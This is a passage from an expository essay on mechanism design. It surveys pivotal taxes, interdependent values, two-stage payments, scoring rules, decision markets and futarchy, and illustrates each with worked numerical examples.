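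Buying votes with money also favours the rich. Lalley and Weyl therefore suggest giving everyone a stock of "voice credits" to spend across many decisions. Aanund Hylland and Zeckhauser had proposed something similar in 1979 for choosing quantities of several public goods. Each person gets the same number of points to divide among the goods, and their influence on each quantity is the square root of the points they spend on it. But as Tideman and Plassmann note, a point isn't worth the same number of dollars to everyone, so the result is efficient in dollars only by chance. Voters gain expected influence on one issue by giving up influence on others, and the people they outvote receive nothing.

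### Risking a fee, or the vote

In *A fair pivotal mechanism for nonpecuniary public goods* (2011), the mathematician Marcus Pivato kept the pivotal tax but changed its form so that wealth would matter less. He notes that the richest tenth of Americans earned nearly half of all income in 2007. If the values people reported rose in proportion to their income, that tenth could control nearly every decision.

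Under his mechanism, each voter rates every option between 0 and 1, and the option with the highest total wins. A pivotal voter pays a fixed fee with a probability equal to the net loss that the others reported. Suppose the fee is $1,000 and a voter rates A at 0.3 and B at 0, while the others together prefer B by 0.2. A wins, and she has a 20 percent chance of paying $1,000.

The lottery removes the need to assume that a dollar always matters equally. Paying $200 may hurt someone more than twice as much as paying $100, but a 20 percent chance of paying a given fee is exactly twice as bad as a 10 percent chance for anyone who judges risks by their average effect on well-being. The voter therefore again does best by rating truthfully, giving each option a rating equal to its benefit to her as a fraction of the harm of paying the fee.

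To remove the advantage of wealth, Pivato divides voters into groups by wealth, such as percentiles, and sets a different fee for each group. After each referendum, the government raises the fee for groups with above-average ratings and lowers it for groups with below-average ratings. It also charges half of each group slightly more than the other half, to learn how strongly ratings respond to the fee. After enough referendums, every group has about the same average influence.

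This works only if rich and poor care equally about politics on average. If a series of cuts to public services threatened poor people most, they would rate the options further apart, and the government would raise their fees. Ratings are also capped at 1, however much a voter cares. Pivato would raise all the fees if too many voters reached the cap. He guesses that a middle-class voter's fee would have to be a few thousand dollars to keep that share below 1 percent.

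*A non-monetary form of Clarke pivotal voting* (Pivato, 2007) replaces the tax on pivotal voters with a risk of long-term exclusion from the mechanism and all other formal political participation. Everyone starts with the same participation rights to lose, so the rich have no monetary advantage. But exclusion does little to deter someone who doesn't expect to vote again, and it is more likely to remove people who care strongly about the decisions.

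Both versions hold voters to account for their actual influence. Only a pivotal voter risks a penalty, and the other voters' reports determine its probability. Chance then decides whether she is penalized, so two voters who caused the same loss can end up with very different penalties.

### Budgets, projects and companies

*Strategy-proof Budgeting via a VCG-like Mechanism* (Wagner and Meir, 2023) adapts the pivotal mechanism so that residents can choose a town's tax and how to spend its budget at the same time. Suppose the town has $100 and three residents. One wants each person to add $20 and would spend the resulting $160 on education, parks and transport in the proportions 20, 30 and 50. Another would use the same proportions but wants to hand $20 back to each resident and spend only $40. Each resident's preferred tax reveals how much they care about money compared with public services,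 so Wagner and Meir don't need to assume that a dollar matters equally to everyone.

The mechanism infers each resident's preferences from her ideal budget, picks the budget with the highest total benefit, and charges each resident for the loss she causes the others. It converts this loss into dollars using her own attitude to money, so someone who minds parting with money less pays more for the same loss. Almost any false report shifts the budget, so reporting truthfully is strictly best. If a group agrees to lie, each member would therefore do better by breaking the agreement and telling the truth. The two voters who exaggerated together in the choice between A and B had no such reason to break theirs.

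The designer has to assume how quickly the benefit of spending on each service falls off, and the calculation is accurate only if that assumption is. Residents are charged for their actual influence, but Wagner and Meir show that under further assumptions the charges become negligible in a large population.

Loren Fryxell, an economist at Oxford, objects to charging people when a project doesn't go ahead, as happened with the $30 project that Apt's group turned down. Fryxell's *A Solution to the Public Good Provision Problem* proposes a "cost-sharing pivotal mechanism" for governments that can tax a large population. The mechanism is strategy-proof and efficient, and its budget comes close to balancing as the population grows. If nobody pays when nothing is built, a voter can owe a tax for pushing a project through but not for stopping one. She is then accountable for only part of her influence,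 which may suit a town where doing nothing is the natural starting point.

Companies are a more promising setting than towns in some respects, because they already exist to make money and their decision-makers are few enough to identify. Yair Listokin, a law professor at Yale, argues in *The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves "Pivotal Mechanism" as an Alternative to Voting for Organizational Control* (2015) that the law should let companies choose the pivotal mechanism instead of shareholder voting. He gives the example of a firm that has two equal shareholders and owes a creditor $40. The firm can take a safe $50, or a gamble with a 40 percent chance of $100 and a 60 percent chance of nothing.

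| | Gamble | Safe option | Preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each shareholder | $12 | $5 | gamble, by $7 |
| Creditor | $16 | $40 | safe option, by $24 |
| Total | $40 | $50 | safe option, by $10 |

The shareholders would vote for the gamble, because the creditor bears most of the loss if it fails. Under the pivotal mechanism, the creditor takes part and the firm chooses the safe option, which is the better decision. But the creditor has to pay $14 to stop the shareholders from gambling with her money. The tax charges her for her actual effect on them, while they owe nothing for having tried to shift a loss onto her. Listokin accepts such payments as a drawback of the mechanism.

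Listokin also proposes that similar companies swap their tax revenue, as Tideman and Tullock had suggested for towns. To limit collusion, anyone who owns several shares would make a single report for all of them. An owner who could report separately for each share could exaggerate on all of them and avoid the tax without having to trust anyone else. He thinks the mechanism would work best in condominiums and in companies with few owners.

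He would also use it when shareholders all want the highest profit but disagree about which option will earn it. If one shareholder has good evidence that an option would earn an extra $60 a share, that option would benefit the others too, and they would change their own reports if they knew what she knew. The proof that truth is the best report assumes that each person already knows what the options are worth to them, which these shareholders do not.

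## 2001 to 2010: when one voter knows what a decision will do to another

A shareholder with good evidence about a project's profits knows something about what the project is worth to the other shareholders. Economists call values *interdependent* when one voter has information that bears on what an option is worth to another. The pivotal tax charges a voter for the losses that others report, so it can be the wrong amount when the others don't know what they stand to lose.

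Suppose two neighbours are deciding whether to dig a drainage ditch, which would cost them nothing. The ditch is worth $10 to the first neighbour whichever way the ground slopes. If the ground slopes one way, the ditch will drain the second neighbour's field, which is worth $20 to her. If it slopes the other way, the ditch will flood her field, and she will lose $30. Only the first neighbour knows which way the ground slopes. They should dig if the ditch would drain the field, for a total gain of $30, but not if it would flood the field, for a total loss of $20.

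He learns that the ground is bad. The group asks him about it, works out her value from his answer, and applies the pivotal mechanism:

| What he says | Her value, as the group computes it | Decision | His tax | His gain | Her real gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Bad" (true) | −$30 | don't dig | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| "Good" (false) | $20 | dig | $0 | $10 | −$30 |

He lies, gains $10 and pays nothing, because the group finds that he isn't pivotal. Her value of $20 would have been enough to get the ditch dug without his $10, but the group computed that $20 from what he told it.

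The group could use her own estimate instead of his survey. If she thinks good and bad ground are equally likely, the ditch is worth −$5 to her on average, and she reports that. He reports $10, they dig, and he pays a pivotal tax of $5. He pays the same $5 whether her field drains or floods, so he still has no reason to warn her. If he told her the ground was good, she would have no reason to believe him, because convincing her would save him the $5 whether or not it was true.

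### Why a charge at the time of the vote doesn't help

The group might try charging him for the answer "good". The ditch is worth $10 to him on either kind of ground, so he will say "good" on both if the charge is below $10 and "bad" on both if it is higher. At exactly $10 he doesn't care which he says, so he might as well tell the truth. But the group doesn't know that the ditch is worth $10 to him. If his value could be anything from $8 to $12, the group would learn from his answer to a $10 charge whether the ditch is worth more than $10 to him, but nothing about the ground.

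Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, proved a general theorem about this difficulty. Like Clarke, they assume that each person's well-being is a value plus money. They also assume that each person's information is statistically independent of everyone else's. If at least one person has information that affects which option is best and what an option is worth to others, but not what it is worth to that person, then no mechanism both gets truthful reports and always chooses the best option.

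The theorem is strong because it places few requirements on the mechanism. The group may bring in or throw away any amount of money, and an honest report only has to be best on average for someone who expects the others to be honest, as under the expected externality mechanism.

Their main theorem covers information that affects its owner as well as others. Suppose a town is choosing between sites A and B for a market, and one trader has studied both. Each extra point in her private assessment of A is worth $1 to her and $1 to the other residents combined. Each extra point for B is worth $1 to her and $3 to the others.

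If her assessment of each site were four points higher, both sites would be worth $4 more to her. Her preference between them would not change, and she would respond to any set of payments in the same way. But A would be worth $8 more to the town and B $16 more. If A had been ahead by less than $8, the town should switch to B, and it could not learn this from her behaviour.

The town can get her to reveal her information only if she and the town give good news about A the same weight relative to good news about B. Jehiel and Moldovanu call this a congruence condition. When people hold more than one piece of relevant information, the condition holds only by coincidence or in a few special cases. In one of their examples, an auction, it fails whenever the bidders' values depend on one another's information, even slightly. But when the dependence is slight, the loss is probably small, because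 a group that ignored the information would seldom make a large mistake.

### Where the best decision is still possible

The ordinary case for the pivotal mechanism, in which nobody's information affects anyone else, meets the condition. So does the symmetric case where each piece of news is worth the same to everybody. Listokin's shareholders nearly fit this case if they hold equal numbers of shares and want only the highest profit. A shareholder with good news about a project gains as much as anyone else from sharing it, so she needs no special payment. This reasoning does not apply to the creditor who stands to lose from the project.

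Honest reports are easier to get when each person's information comes down to a single number. Suppose everyone knows the ditch is worth $12 to the first neighbour on good ground and $10 on bad ground. With an $11 charge for digging, he would gain $1 by saying "good" when the ground is good and lose $1 by saying it when the ground is bad, so he would report truthfully. The ground makes little difference to him, but he, like her, values the ditch more when it is good.

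This would fail if the ditch were instead worth $10 to him on good ground and $12 on bad ground, because he would accept on bad ground any charge he would accept on good ground. Jehiel and Moldovanu proved that when each person's information is a single number, payments that lead to the efficient decision exist if news that makes an option relatively better for the person who has it also makes that option relatively better for the whole group.

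Even then the guarantee is weaker than the pivotal mechanism's. *Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing* (2018) explains that telling the truth can't be the best choice regardless of what the others report, because one person's false report could lead the organiser to overcharge somebody else. At most, telling the truth is best when the others are also truthful. Chung and Ely (2019) add that nobody had shown that the extensions of VCG to interdependent values were as robust as the original mechanisms.

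The group is also better off if several people know about the ground. Jehiel and Moldovanu suspected that efficient mechanisms exist when people's information is correlated, though the known schemes of this kind can require unlimited payments. A person is "informationally small" if the others' combined information leaves little for that person to add. McLean and Postlewaite, in *Informational size and two-stage mechanisms*, report that small changes to VCG payments make truthful reporting the best choice again for such people. In their version, the group first collects and announces the information that affects more than one person, then runs an ordinary VCG mechanism. This could work well if ten neighbours had surveyed the ground, but the man with the only survey is far from informationally small.

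Sometimes a voter hasn't thought of the question she would need to ask. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (Pram and Schipper, 2025) gives the example of a builder who knows that digging near a railway station can turn up an unexploded bomb from the Second World War. A client who has never considered this can't ask about it, and the builder may prefer not to bring it up.

Under their mechanism, everyone first reports what the project is worth to them and any considerations they have in mind. A mediator shares the considerations with everybody, people revise their reports, and the process repeats until nobody has anything to add. The payments resemble Clarke's, with an extra reward for raising a new consideration. The reward depends on how much the consideration could matter to the group, and a participant receives it only if he alone raised everyone to the final level of awareness.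 The other participants pay for it.

This avoids Jehiel and Moldovanu's result because people can lie about their awareness in only one direction. The builder can keep quiet about bombs he has thought of, but he can't bring up a danger that has never occurred to him, so a large enough reward will get him to speak up. One drawback is that someone may join willingly and later regret it when she finds that she must pay for other people's foresight.

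The mechanism also assumes that people can judge what an option is worth to them once they have heard all the considerations. If the first neighbour mentions that ditches sometimes flood fields, the second can take that into account. But she still doesn't know which way the ground slopes, and the first neighbour still has a reason to mislead her.

### Decide first, pay later

All of these payments are settled at the time of the decision. Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, pointed out that the impossibility results had implicitly assumed that people can't observe what the decision turned out to be worth to them. If they can, the group can wait. His mechanism has two stages:

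1. Everyone reports what they know, and the group chooses the option that is best according to these reports.
2. The decision takes effect, and everyone sees what it has been worth to them. They report this amount, and each person receives the sum of what the others report.

As in any Groves mechanism, the group can add or subtract an amount that doesn't depend on the person's own reports. The new element is that the others' actual gains and losses replace the ones they expected. The first neighbour's position is now as follows, leaving out that extra amount:

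| | He says "good" and they dig | He says "bad" and they don't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ground is good | $10 + $20 = **$30** | $0 |
| Ground is bad | $10 − $30 = −$20 | **$0** |

When the ground is bad, he compares a $20 loss ($10 − $30) with getting nothing, so he tells the truth. The group doesn't need to know in advance what the ditch is worth to him. That requirement was the obstacle to charging him for his answer.

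He also pays if he makes an honest mistake. Suppose his survey is inconclusive and he thinks good and bad ground are equally likely. On average the ditch is worth $5 to the two of them, so they should dig, and he expects to gain $5 by saying what he thinks. But half the time he will end up $20 worse off, though he did nothing wrong. If he dislikes risk, he may say the ground is worse than he believes. Vickrey's rule for road accidents, which makes people pay for damage whether or not they were at fault, has the same effect on a cautious driver.

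#### The second report

The weak point is the second neighbour's report of how things turned out. Her payment depends on what he reports, not on her own second report. When her field floods, she would be equally well off reporting a loss of $30, a loss of $1,000, or a gain of $20. She can make him pay $1,000 if she is angry with him, or let him off if they are friends. Mezzetti's mechanism therefore requires people to tell the truth when they have nothing to gain from it, and he won't tell the truth at the first stage unless he expects her to do so at the second. This is a lot to assume, because people in experiments often misreport when doing so doesn't reduce their payoff.

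*Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Nath, Zoeter and colleagues, 2015) gives participants a reason to report accurately what they received from a decision. It studies repeated decisions, such as hospitals sending scans to outside specialists, where the hospital knows how hard a case is and the specialist knows how good their own staff are. After each decision, a participant reports what she received and pays a penalty equal to the square of the difference between that figure and the one implied by the first-stage reports. If everyone was honest at the first stage, she avoids the penalty only by reporting the true figure.

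The penalty makes things worse if someone lied at the first stage. Suppose the first neighbour falsely said "good", the ditch was dug, and the second neighbour's field flooded. The first-stage reports implied that she would gain $20. If she truthfully reports −$30, she is off by $50 and owes $2,500, so she is better off reporting a $20 gain. The first neighbour then collects $20, even though his lie led to the flood.

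Nath and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee fails if people can see one another's first reports, and they keep those reports secret. Secrecy wouldn't help in the case of the ditch, because the neighbours dig only if he says "good", so she knows what he said as soon as the digging starts.

### Paying for completed work

The group doesn't have to rely on her report if anyone can see what happened. In *Fault tolerant mechanism design*, Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2008) worked out this case for hiring contractors. Each contractor privately knows what a job would cost to attempt and how likely the attempt is to succeed. The chance of success also matters to the client, who loses if the job fails.

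In their example, a job is worth $210 to the client if someone completes it, and three contractors could try:

| Contractor | Cost | Chance of success | Expected total gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $30 | 50% | $75 |
| 2 | $100 | 100% | $110 |
| 3 | $60 | 90% | $129 |

Contractor 3 should get the job. If the client used an ordinary VCG payment based on the reported chances of success, contractor 1 could claim to be certain of success, which would make its expected total gain look like $180. It would win the job and receive $210 less the $129 that the client and contractor 3 could have had without contractor 1. It would therefore receive $81 for work that costs $30, whether or not the work succeeds, so every contractor would claim to be certain.

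Porter and colleagues base the payment on the result instead of the reported chance of success. The winner receives $210 if it completes the job and nothing if it doesn't, and either way pays the best expected gain available without that contractor. By claiming to be certain, Contractor 1 would now receive $81 if it succeeded and pay $129 if it failed, for an average loss of $54 after its $30 cost. Contractor 3 receives $100 if it succeeds and pays $110 if it fails, for an average gain of $19 after its costs.

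A winner's average gain equals its true expected total gain minus the highest one its rivals reported. This is positive only for the contractor who should have the job, so a contractor can't gain on average by exaggerating, whatever the others report. The guarantee is as strong as the pivotal mechanism's, except that it holds only on average. According to *Efficient Task Collaboration with Execution Uncertainty* (2015), payments of this kind make truth the best report if and only if the participants are neutral about the risk of failure. Contractor 3 has a one in ten chance of losing $170, counting its costs. Porter and colleagues didn't know how to reduce such losses in general.

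Getting people to report truthfully is harder when one person's work depends on another's. In an example from Porter and colleagues, one courier must carry a parcel halfway before a second can finish the delivery, and each has an even chance of success. The second courier receives $18 if the parcel arrives and pays $2 if it doesn't, even if the parcel never reached him. He comes out ahead on average if the first courier was honest. If the first courier claimed an even chance but always fails, the second always loses $2, and would have done better to report that he always fails too. A truthful report is therefore best only if the others are truthful.

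The client can also pay more than the work is worth. If two jobs are worth $3 together and nothing separately, and each can be done only by a different contractor, losing either contractor would lose the full $3. Each contractor therefore gets credit for $3, and the client pays $6. Similarly, in Zeckhauser's scheme for car accidents, each driver was blamed for the whole cost of the collision and had to pay it.

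If the client can check the contractors' real costs afterwards, it can use a gentler scheme, repaying each contractor's cost and adding a small fixed share of the actual total gain. With a share of 5 percent, contractor 3 would get $7.50 on top of its costs for succeeding and lose $3 for failing. Each contractor then wants the client to choose well, as long as the others are honest, but a small share gives it little reason to report carefully.

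Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues (2014), in *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation*, extend the idea to cases where other people know something about a contractor's reliability. In one example, a supplier sincerely believes its images are good enough for a film company, but the company disagrees. The mechanism combines everyone's opinion of each contractor and makes payments depend on whether the job succeeded. One round of reports is enough because people can observe success and nobody has a direct interest in which other contractor gets the job.

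Voters do have a direct interest, because they all have to live with the decision. For the ditch, the payments would have to reflect what each result is worth to the second neighbour. She could state in advance that a drained field is worth $20 to her and a flooded one −$30. The first neighbour would then receive $20 if the field drained or pay $30 if it flooded, and she could not change the amount with a later report. If he is honest about the ground, she also does best to state her figures truthfully, by the usual Groves argument. But the two have to think of every result that matters beforehand and agree afterwards on which one occurred, which is easier for a flooded field than for a new school curriculum.

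### The option the group didn't choose

Mezzetti's payments and those of Porter and colleagues are *outcome-contingent*, meaning the group sets them only after seeing the result. But the group never sees the result of the option it rejected, which matters more for one scheme than for the other.

| Payment | What it takes from reports made before the decision | What it takes from the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
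| Pivotal tax | the others' values for the chosen option and for the one they would have chosen | nothing |
| Mezzetti's two-stage payment | at most the extra amount | what the others say the chosen option brought them |
| Porter and colleagues' payment | what the best rival would have achieved | whether the winner completed the job |
| Charge for the harm a voter actually caused | nothing | the others' gains under the chosen option and under the rejected one |

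Only the last of these requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. To give the first neighbour a reason to be truthful, the group just has to pay him what the second neighbour gets from the option it chooses. He compares the two options himself before he answers.

But the group must measure her position the same way whether or not it digs. Suppose the ground is good, and he knows that crop prices will fall, which will cost her $40 either way. If she reports how her whole year went, she will report −$20 with the ditch and −$40 without it. He ends up with $10 − $20 = −$10 if they dig and −$40 if they don't, so he still says "good". If instead she reports only when the group has dug a ditch, and her result otherwise counts as zero, he compares −$10 with $0 and says "bad". The group loses a ditch worth $30. To avoid this, she must either report after every decision, including a decision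 to do nothing, or work out how much of her result came from the ditch. The second method requires knowing how her year would have gone without it.

The extra amount also depends on the rejected option. This amount doesn't change a person's incentives, but it determines whether his payment matches what he did for the others. In the contractors' case, the extra amount is the $110 that the client could have expected from contractor 2. Because contractor 2 never attempts the job, nobody finds out whether it would have succeeded. It could therefore understate its cost as $82 without losing anything, which would raise its apparent contribution to $128 and cut contractor 3's average gain from $19 to $1.

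The problem is worse with the ditch. Suppose the second neighbour thinks there is a 70 percent chance the ground is good, which makes the ditch worth $5 to her on average. She would dig if she were deciding alone. The first neighbour truthfully says the ground is bad, so they don't dig, and he saves her $30. Clarke's rule, applied to what she believed beforehand, charges him $5 for stopping a project she wanted. The group can't credit him with the $30 instead, because no flood took place and it has only his word that one would have. If it paid him $30 for every warning, he would warn her about good ground too.

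Nath and colleagues avoid this by studying only the choice of a team, in which each member's value depends on the abilities of the other members. Once a specialist is off the team, her abilities no longer affect the others, so their reports are enough to work out how well they would have done without her. A voter's information about how the ground slopes is different, because the slope affects the other voters whether or not he takes part.

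He may therefore prefer not to take part. If he reports that the ground is bad, he pays $5. If he stays at home and she infers nothing from his silence, she digs the ditch, he gains $10, and her field floods. Kunimoto and Zhang (2020), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values*, found a similar problem in a simple example with a buyer and a seller. The two-stage Groves mechanism led them to tell the truth and to trade exactly when they should, but it never guaranteed that both would agree to take part.

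## 1999 to 2020: paying for forecasts and paying for good decisions

The first neighbour matters to the group because he can predict what the ditch will do to the field. The group could pay him according to how accurate his prediction is, instead of charging him for his influence on the decision. In 1950, Glenn Brier published a formula for scoring weather forecasts in this way. The forecaster gives each possible result a probability. His score is twice the probability he gave to the result that occurred, minus the sum of the squares of all his probabilities.

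Suppose he gives a project a 60 percent chance of success. The squares are 0.36 and 0.16, which add up to 0.52, so he scores 1.2 − 0.52 = 0.68 if the project succeeds and 0.8 − 0.52 = 0.28 if it fails. If he really believes the chance is 60 percent, any other report lowers the score he can expect:

| Reported chance of success | Score if it succeeds | Score if it fails | Average score if the real chance is 60% |
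| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.68 | 0.28 | **0.52** |
| 80% | 0.92 | −0.28 | 0.44 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

When there are two possible results, misstating the probability by e lowers the average score by 2e². Statisticians call a formula a *proper scoring rule* if an honest report gives the highest average score, and *strictly* proper if every other report gives a lower one. The second condition matters because paying every forecaster a flat $5 is also proper, as Chen, Kash and colleagues point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014).

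The voter who gave the flood wall a 95 percent chance of holding would score 0.995 if it held and −0.805 if it failed, whether or not his vote changed the decision.

### Decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson wanted to use forecasts like these to choose policies. He recalls in *My Best Idea* (2026) that he first posted the proposal in April 1996 and that it combined two familiar ideas: speculative markets are good at pooling what many people know, and information is mostly valuable when it bears on a particular decision. He published it in 1999 under the name *decision markets*.

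Suppose a town is deciding whether to build a bypass and wants the choice that will lead to higher average incomes in five years. It opens two sets of bets on what the average income will be then. Bets in the first set stand only if the town builds the bypass, and bets in the second stand only if it doesn't. The town refunds everyone who bet in the set that doesn't apply. If the prices imply higher incomes with the bypass than without it, the town builds it.

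Hanson calls a government that works this way a *futarchy*, in which "we would vote on values, but bet on beliefs". *Futarchy*, his short manifesto, has elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, which officials calculate after the fact. The measure could start from national income and also account for health, leisure, inequality and the environment. A proposal becomes law when the betting clearly shows that it would raise expected welfare. Hanson argues that many countries are poor because they adopted policies that some people had good reason to think harmful. Putting those people in charge wouldn't help, since they might govern for their own benefit. A market pays them for what they know without giving them power, and people who bet without knowing much lose money and eventually stop.

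Hanson's evidence is that market prices have often beaten official or expert forecasts. Orange juice futures improve on government weather forecasts, and bets on Hewlett-Packard's printer sales beat the company's own predictions. Some conditional markets also existed before he published. In 1996 the Iowa Electronic Markets took bets on each party's share of the presidential vote given each possible Republican nominee. *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems* (Berg and Rietz, 2003) uses these markets to show how a party could choose its candidate. None of this evidence tests how a government would do if it had to follow the prices. Hanson says it was hard to find organisations willing to try decision markets, and that trials have begun only in the last few years.

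Under futarchy, voters choose the measure of welfare but face no penalty for their choice. Traders lose money if they are wrong about how to raise welfare by that measure.

Hanson also worked out how to run such a market with a scoring rule. The sponsor posts an opening forecast, and each trader may replace the current forecast with a new one. When the result is known, each trader receives their own forecast's score minus the score of the one they replaced. Someone who raises a forecast from 60 to 80 percent gains 0.24 if the event happens and loses 0.56 if it doesn't. A trader who agrees with the current forecast has nothing to gain by changing it. The scores of the intermediate forecasts cancel, so the sponsor pays only for the improvement from the first forecast to the last, however many people trade.

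Even when no decision depends on the forecast, such a market guarantees honesty only from traders who think about one trade at a time. Someone who plans to trade twice may post a false forecast, wait for others to follow it, and then profit by correcting it.

### When the forecast chooses the option

The town never learns what would have happened under the option it rejects, so it can't score forecasts about that option. In 2010, the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that, because of this, no scoring formula makes honest forecasting the best strategy for every trader if the group always picks the option that looks best in the final forecasts.

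Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever is more likely to make a profit according to the final forecast. The current forecast gives solar a two-in-three chance of profit and wind a two-in-five chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar has only a one-in-three chance.

If he is honest, he lowers the solar forecast to one third, and the company invests in wind. Nobody scores the solar forecasts, and he left the wind forecast unchanged, so he earns nothing. But if he also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, which he knows is the worse investment. He then earns 2 × (1/3)² = 2/9 on average for correcting the solar forecast.

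A trader with good news can have the same motive. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager hiring one of two developers. The market puts the first developer's chance of finishing a project on time at 60 percent and the second's at 80 percent. A trader who thinks the first developer's chance is 70 percent earns nothing for correcting that forecast if the manager hires the second. So he lowers the second developer's forecast below 70 percent, the manager hires the weaker candidate, and the trader is paid for raising the first developer's forecast from 60 to 70 percent.

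Chen and colleagues proved that honest reporting can be strictly best for every trader only if every option has some chance of being chosen. Suppose two traders disagree only about an option that the company is certain to reject. The company will never see how that option would have turned out, so any given report earns both traders the same amount on average. A report that is best for one is therefore best for the other, and because their honest reports differ, honesty can't be strictly best for both.

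They also showed that a partly random choice is enough to give traders a reason to be honest. The company can choose at random with any odds, as long as every option has some chance, and it divides each score by the probability of the option it chose. Suppose it invests in the better-looking option 90 percent of the time and in the other 10 percent of the time. If the last trader is honest, the company picks solar only one time in ten but pays him ten times the score, so his solar correction earns him 2/9, or about 0.22, on average. If he lies about wind, the company picks solar nine times in ten and multiplies the score by only 1.11, so the correction still earns him 0.22 on average. But the company now sometimes picks wind and scores his false forecast, which costs him 2 × (2/5)² = 0.32 on average. Overall, he gains 0.22 by telling the truth and loses 0.10 by lying.

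Chen and colleagues compare the company to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students know which question she will choose, they neglect the others. She can avoid this by drawing the question at random and giving more weight to questions she was unlikely to draw.

The drawback is that the group must sometimes take an option it believes to be worse, and the rarer this is, the larger the scores must be. Replacing a completely wrong forecast with a perfect one earns 2 points if the option was certain to be chosen. If the option had a 10 percent chance, the sponsor may owe 20 points, and at 1 percent it may owe 200. The sponsor's largest possible loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A company choosing between two decent investments might accept a random choice, but a town would have trouble telling its residents that it had closed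 the hospital because of a draw.

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) describes a version of the scheme in which traders buy and sell contracts, as in an ordinary market, instead of submitting probabilities. They earn the same on average in both versions.

### What a price means if the bet can be called off

Called-off bets can also mislead a group when no trader is trying to influence it. Suppose a board will fire its chief executive only if it learns the company is in serious trouble. Traders will then expect a low share price if she is fired, even if firing her would raise the price. According to *Decision Selection Bias*, a decision-maker wants to know what each choice would cause, while the prices estimate what will happen given that the choice is made.

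Hanson had answered this by proposing to let insiders trade and to announce the time of the decision just before it. The blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) that the problem remains even if the decision is based on the prices. Suppose people trade contracts on two coins, each paying $1 if its coin lands heads. When trading ends, the organiser tosses the coin with the higher price and refunds everyone who bought the other. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59 percent chance that it always lands heads. Coin A is the better choice, but if traders expect to discover the truth about B before trading ends, a contract on B is worth almost $1 now. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organiser will toss it, and the contract will pay $1. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and the buyer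 will get a refund.

Someone then ran this as a real market, with the truth about B announced a day before the close. Traders bid B far above A, as Dynomight had predicted, but the final prices were right. Dynomight responded with a harder case, in which each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that trading ends and a 1 in 30 chance that the truth about B is announced. Before either happens, a fair price for B is about 74 cents, because the contract is worth 59 cents on average if trading ends first, but the buyer either makes a profit or gets a refund if the truth comes out first. At that price, the organiser tosses B, the wrong coin, if trading ends first.

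In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), Hanson accepted that prices are badly biased in both cases. He blamed new information that arrives after traders set a price but before someone decides. For the harder case, he proposed opening a market just before each moment when trading could end, with coin A, coin B and waiting as the three options, so that no information can arrive between the price and the decision.

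This seems right for the coins, though the group must then ignore every price except the last ones. It doesn't help the energy company, whose last trader misleads it on purpose when no more information is coming. Random choice solves both problems. Dynomight also offers a proof that no payout formula can work if low prices cancel the bets. Like Chen and colleagues' proof, it relies on the fact that two traders who disagree only about what would happen in the cancelled cases will pay the same for a contract.

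### Why good advice requires a share

Most groups would rather not choose at random. In *Decision Scoring Rules* (2020), Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer work out what a decision-maker can do if she consults an expert, always follows his recommendation, and pays him according to his forecast and the result.

Suppose a village can hold a fair, which has a 0.6 probability of making $100 and otherwise loses $40, or cancel it and lose a $10 deposit for certain. The fair makes $44 on average, so the village should hold it. But suppose the village uses Brier's formula to pay its adviser for his forecast about whichever option it takes. An honest forecast then earns him 0.52 on average for the fair and 1 for cancelling, because the result of cancelling is certain, so he recommends cancelling. The gap can grow when there are more possible results. If the best option has ten equally likely results,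 an honest forecast for it earns only 0.1.

Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that changing the formula doesn't help. If the adviser is always to recommend the best option and describe it honestly, his pay can give him a strict reason to be honest only about the option's expected value to the decision-maker, not about how risky it is.

To see why, imagine a third option, Z, that brings in exactly $44. The village is indifferent between X and Z, so the adviser must be too. If he earned more by recommending Z, he would recommend it even if it brought in slightly less than $44, and the village would be worse off. Honest forecasts for X and Z must therefore earn him the same average pay, say V.

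Suppose option M gives an even chance of getting X or Z. It brings in $100 with probability 0.3, $44 with probability 0.5, and −$40 with probability 0.2, which again averages $44, so an honest forecast for M must also earn V. If the adviser submits M's forecast when the village is actually getting X, or when it is actually getting Z, he can't earn more than V, or he would lie. Since M is an even mix of X and Z, his earnings in these two cases must average V. He therefore earns exactly V in each case and loses nothing by submitting M's forecast for X.

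The same argument fixes how his pay depends on the result. Once he has handed in M's forecast, his pay if the village is certain to make $44 must equal his average pay if it has a 60 percent chance of making $100 and a 40 percent chance of losing $40. Since $44 lies 60 percent of the way from −$40 to $100, his pay for the three results lies on a straight line when plotted against what the village makes. His pay is therefore a fixed amount plus a share of what the village makes. The share can't be negative, or he would want the village to lose money. Oesterheld and Conitzer state the general result in terms of the decision-maker's utility, a number that measures how much she wants each result, so the share is a fixed sum per unit of utility.

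The village can still find out how much the adviser expects the fair to make. It gives him one free 1 percent share in the result and then offers to sell him more, the first for 10 cents, the second for 20 cents, and so on. The prices are the same whichever option he recommends. A share in the fair is worth 44 cents on average, so he buys four, and the village learns that he expects the fair to make between $40 and $50. The free share gives him a reason to recommend the better option even when he expects so little that he buys nothing.

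The village can also use Brier's formula for questions that his recommendation can't affect, such as the result of a survey that will arrive before the decision.

#### Several advisers

The result carries over to a group of experts, as long as each of them could have any possible information about the options. In particular, no expert can be allowed to profit if the project goes badly. In an ordinary market, a trader can *short-sell* a share, which means selling one he doesn't own so that he gains if its value falls. A trader who had short-sold 5 percent of the village's result would lose $2.20 on average if the village held the fair and gain 50 cents if it cancelled, so he would advise it to cancel.

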